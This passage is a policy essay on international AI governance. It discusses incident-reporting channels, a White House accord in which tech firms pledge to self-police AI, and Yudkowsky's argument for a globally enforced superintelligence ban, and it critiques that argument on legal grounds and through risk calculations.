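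A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful before the two sides agree on anything else. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might start a war. A similar rule for AI could require each government to report near misses like the Hugging Face intrusion. Each would have to trust the other not to use the reports to copy a capability or find a weakness.

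On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The auditors might produce evidence useful for a later law, and companies that already pay for audits have less reason to oppose a law that makes their rivals do the same. But a company can break its promise without penalty if it expects to lose to rivals by keeping it, and the accord does not bind Chinese companies.

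Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that a ban on superintelligence has to apply everywhere, because a data centre in Iceland could kill people in every other country. In his view, closing 5% of AI research would only delay the disaster a little, and removing one executive or researcher wouldn't help because others would take over the work. For the same reason, he opposes violence by individuals and wants governments to enforce the ban with force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

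Yudkowsky's argument about universal coverage depends on the kind of risk. If any one developer is enough to cause extinction, stopping all but one achieves very little. But every tonne of emissions avoided reduces warming, and every virus laboratory closed removes one possible source of a leak, so a treaty with incomplete membership could still reduce those risks considerably. Even for AI, delay has some value if researchers use the time to make the systems safer, though Yudkowsky doubts that they could do so soon enough.

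He gives the example of North Korea stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. He argues that the treaty's members should first warn North Korea plainly, then destroy the data centre with conventional weapons if it refuses to shut it down. He accepts the risk that North Korea might respond with nuclear weapons, though he does not expect it to. He wants the threat made clear in advance because wars have started when one government misread another's intentions.

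Such an attack would probably be illegal under present law. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not joined, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from making weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The Council could authorise a strike on a data centre, but any of its five permanent members could veto the strike to protect itself or an ally.

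Even with authorisation, the members would need to estimate the danger. Suppose they thought the data centre had a 10% chance of causing extinction, and an airstrike had a 1% chance of starting a war that caused it. The strike would reduce the risk. But if the data centre's true chance was 0.1%, the strike would make extinction ten times more likely. Inspections under the draft treaty don't require this calculation because they count chips and operations, but a government deciding whether to bomb another country would have to make it.
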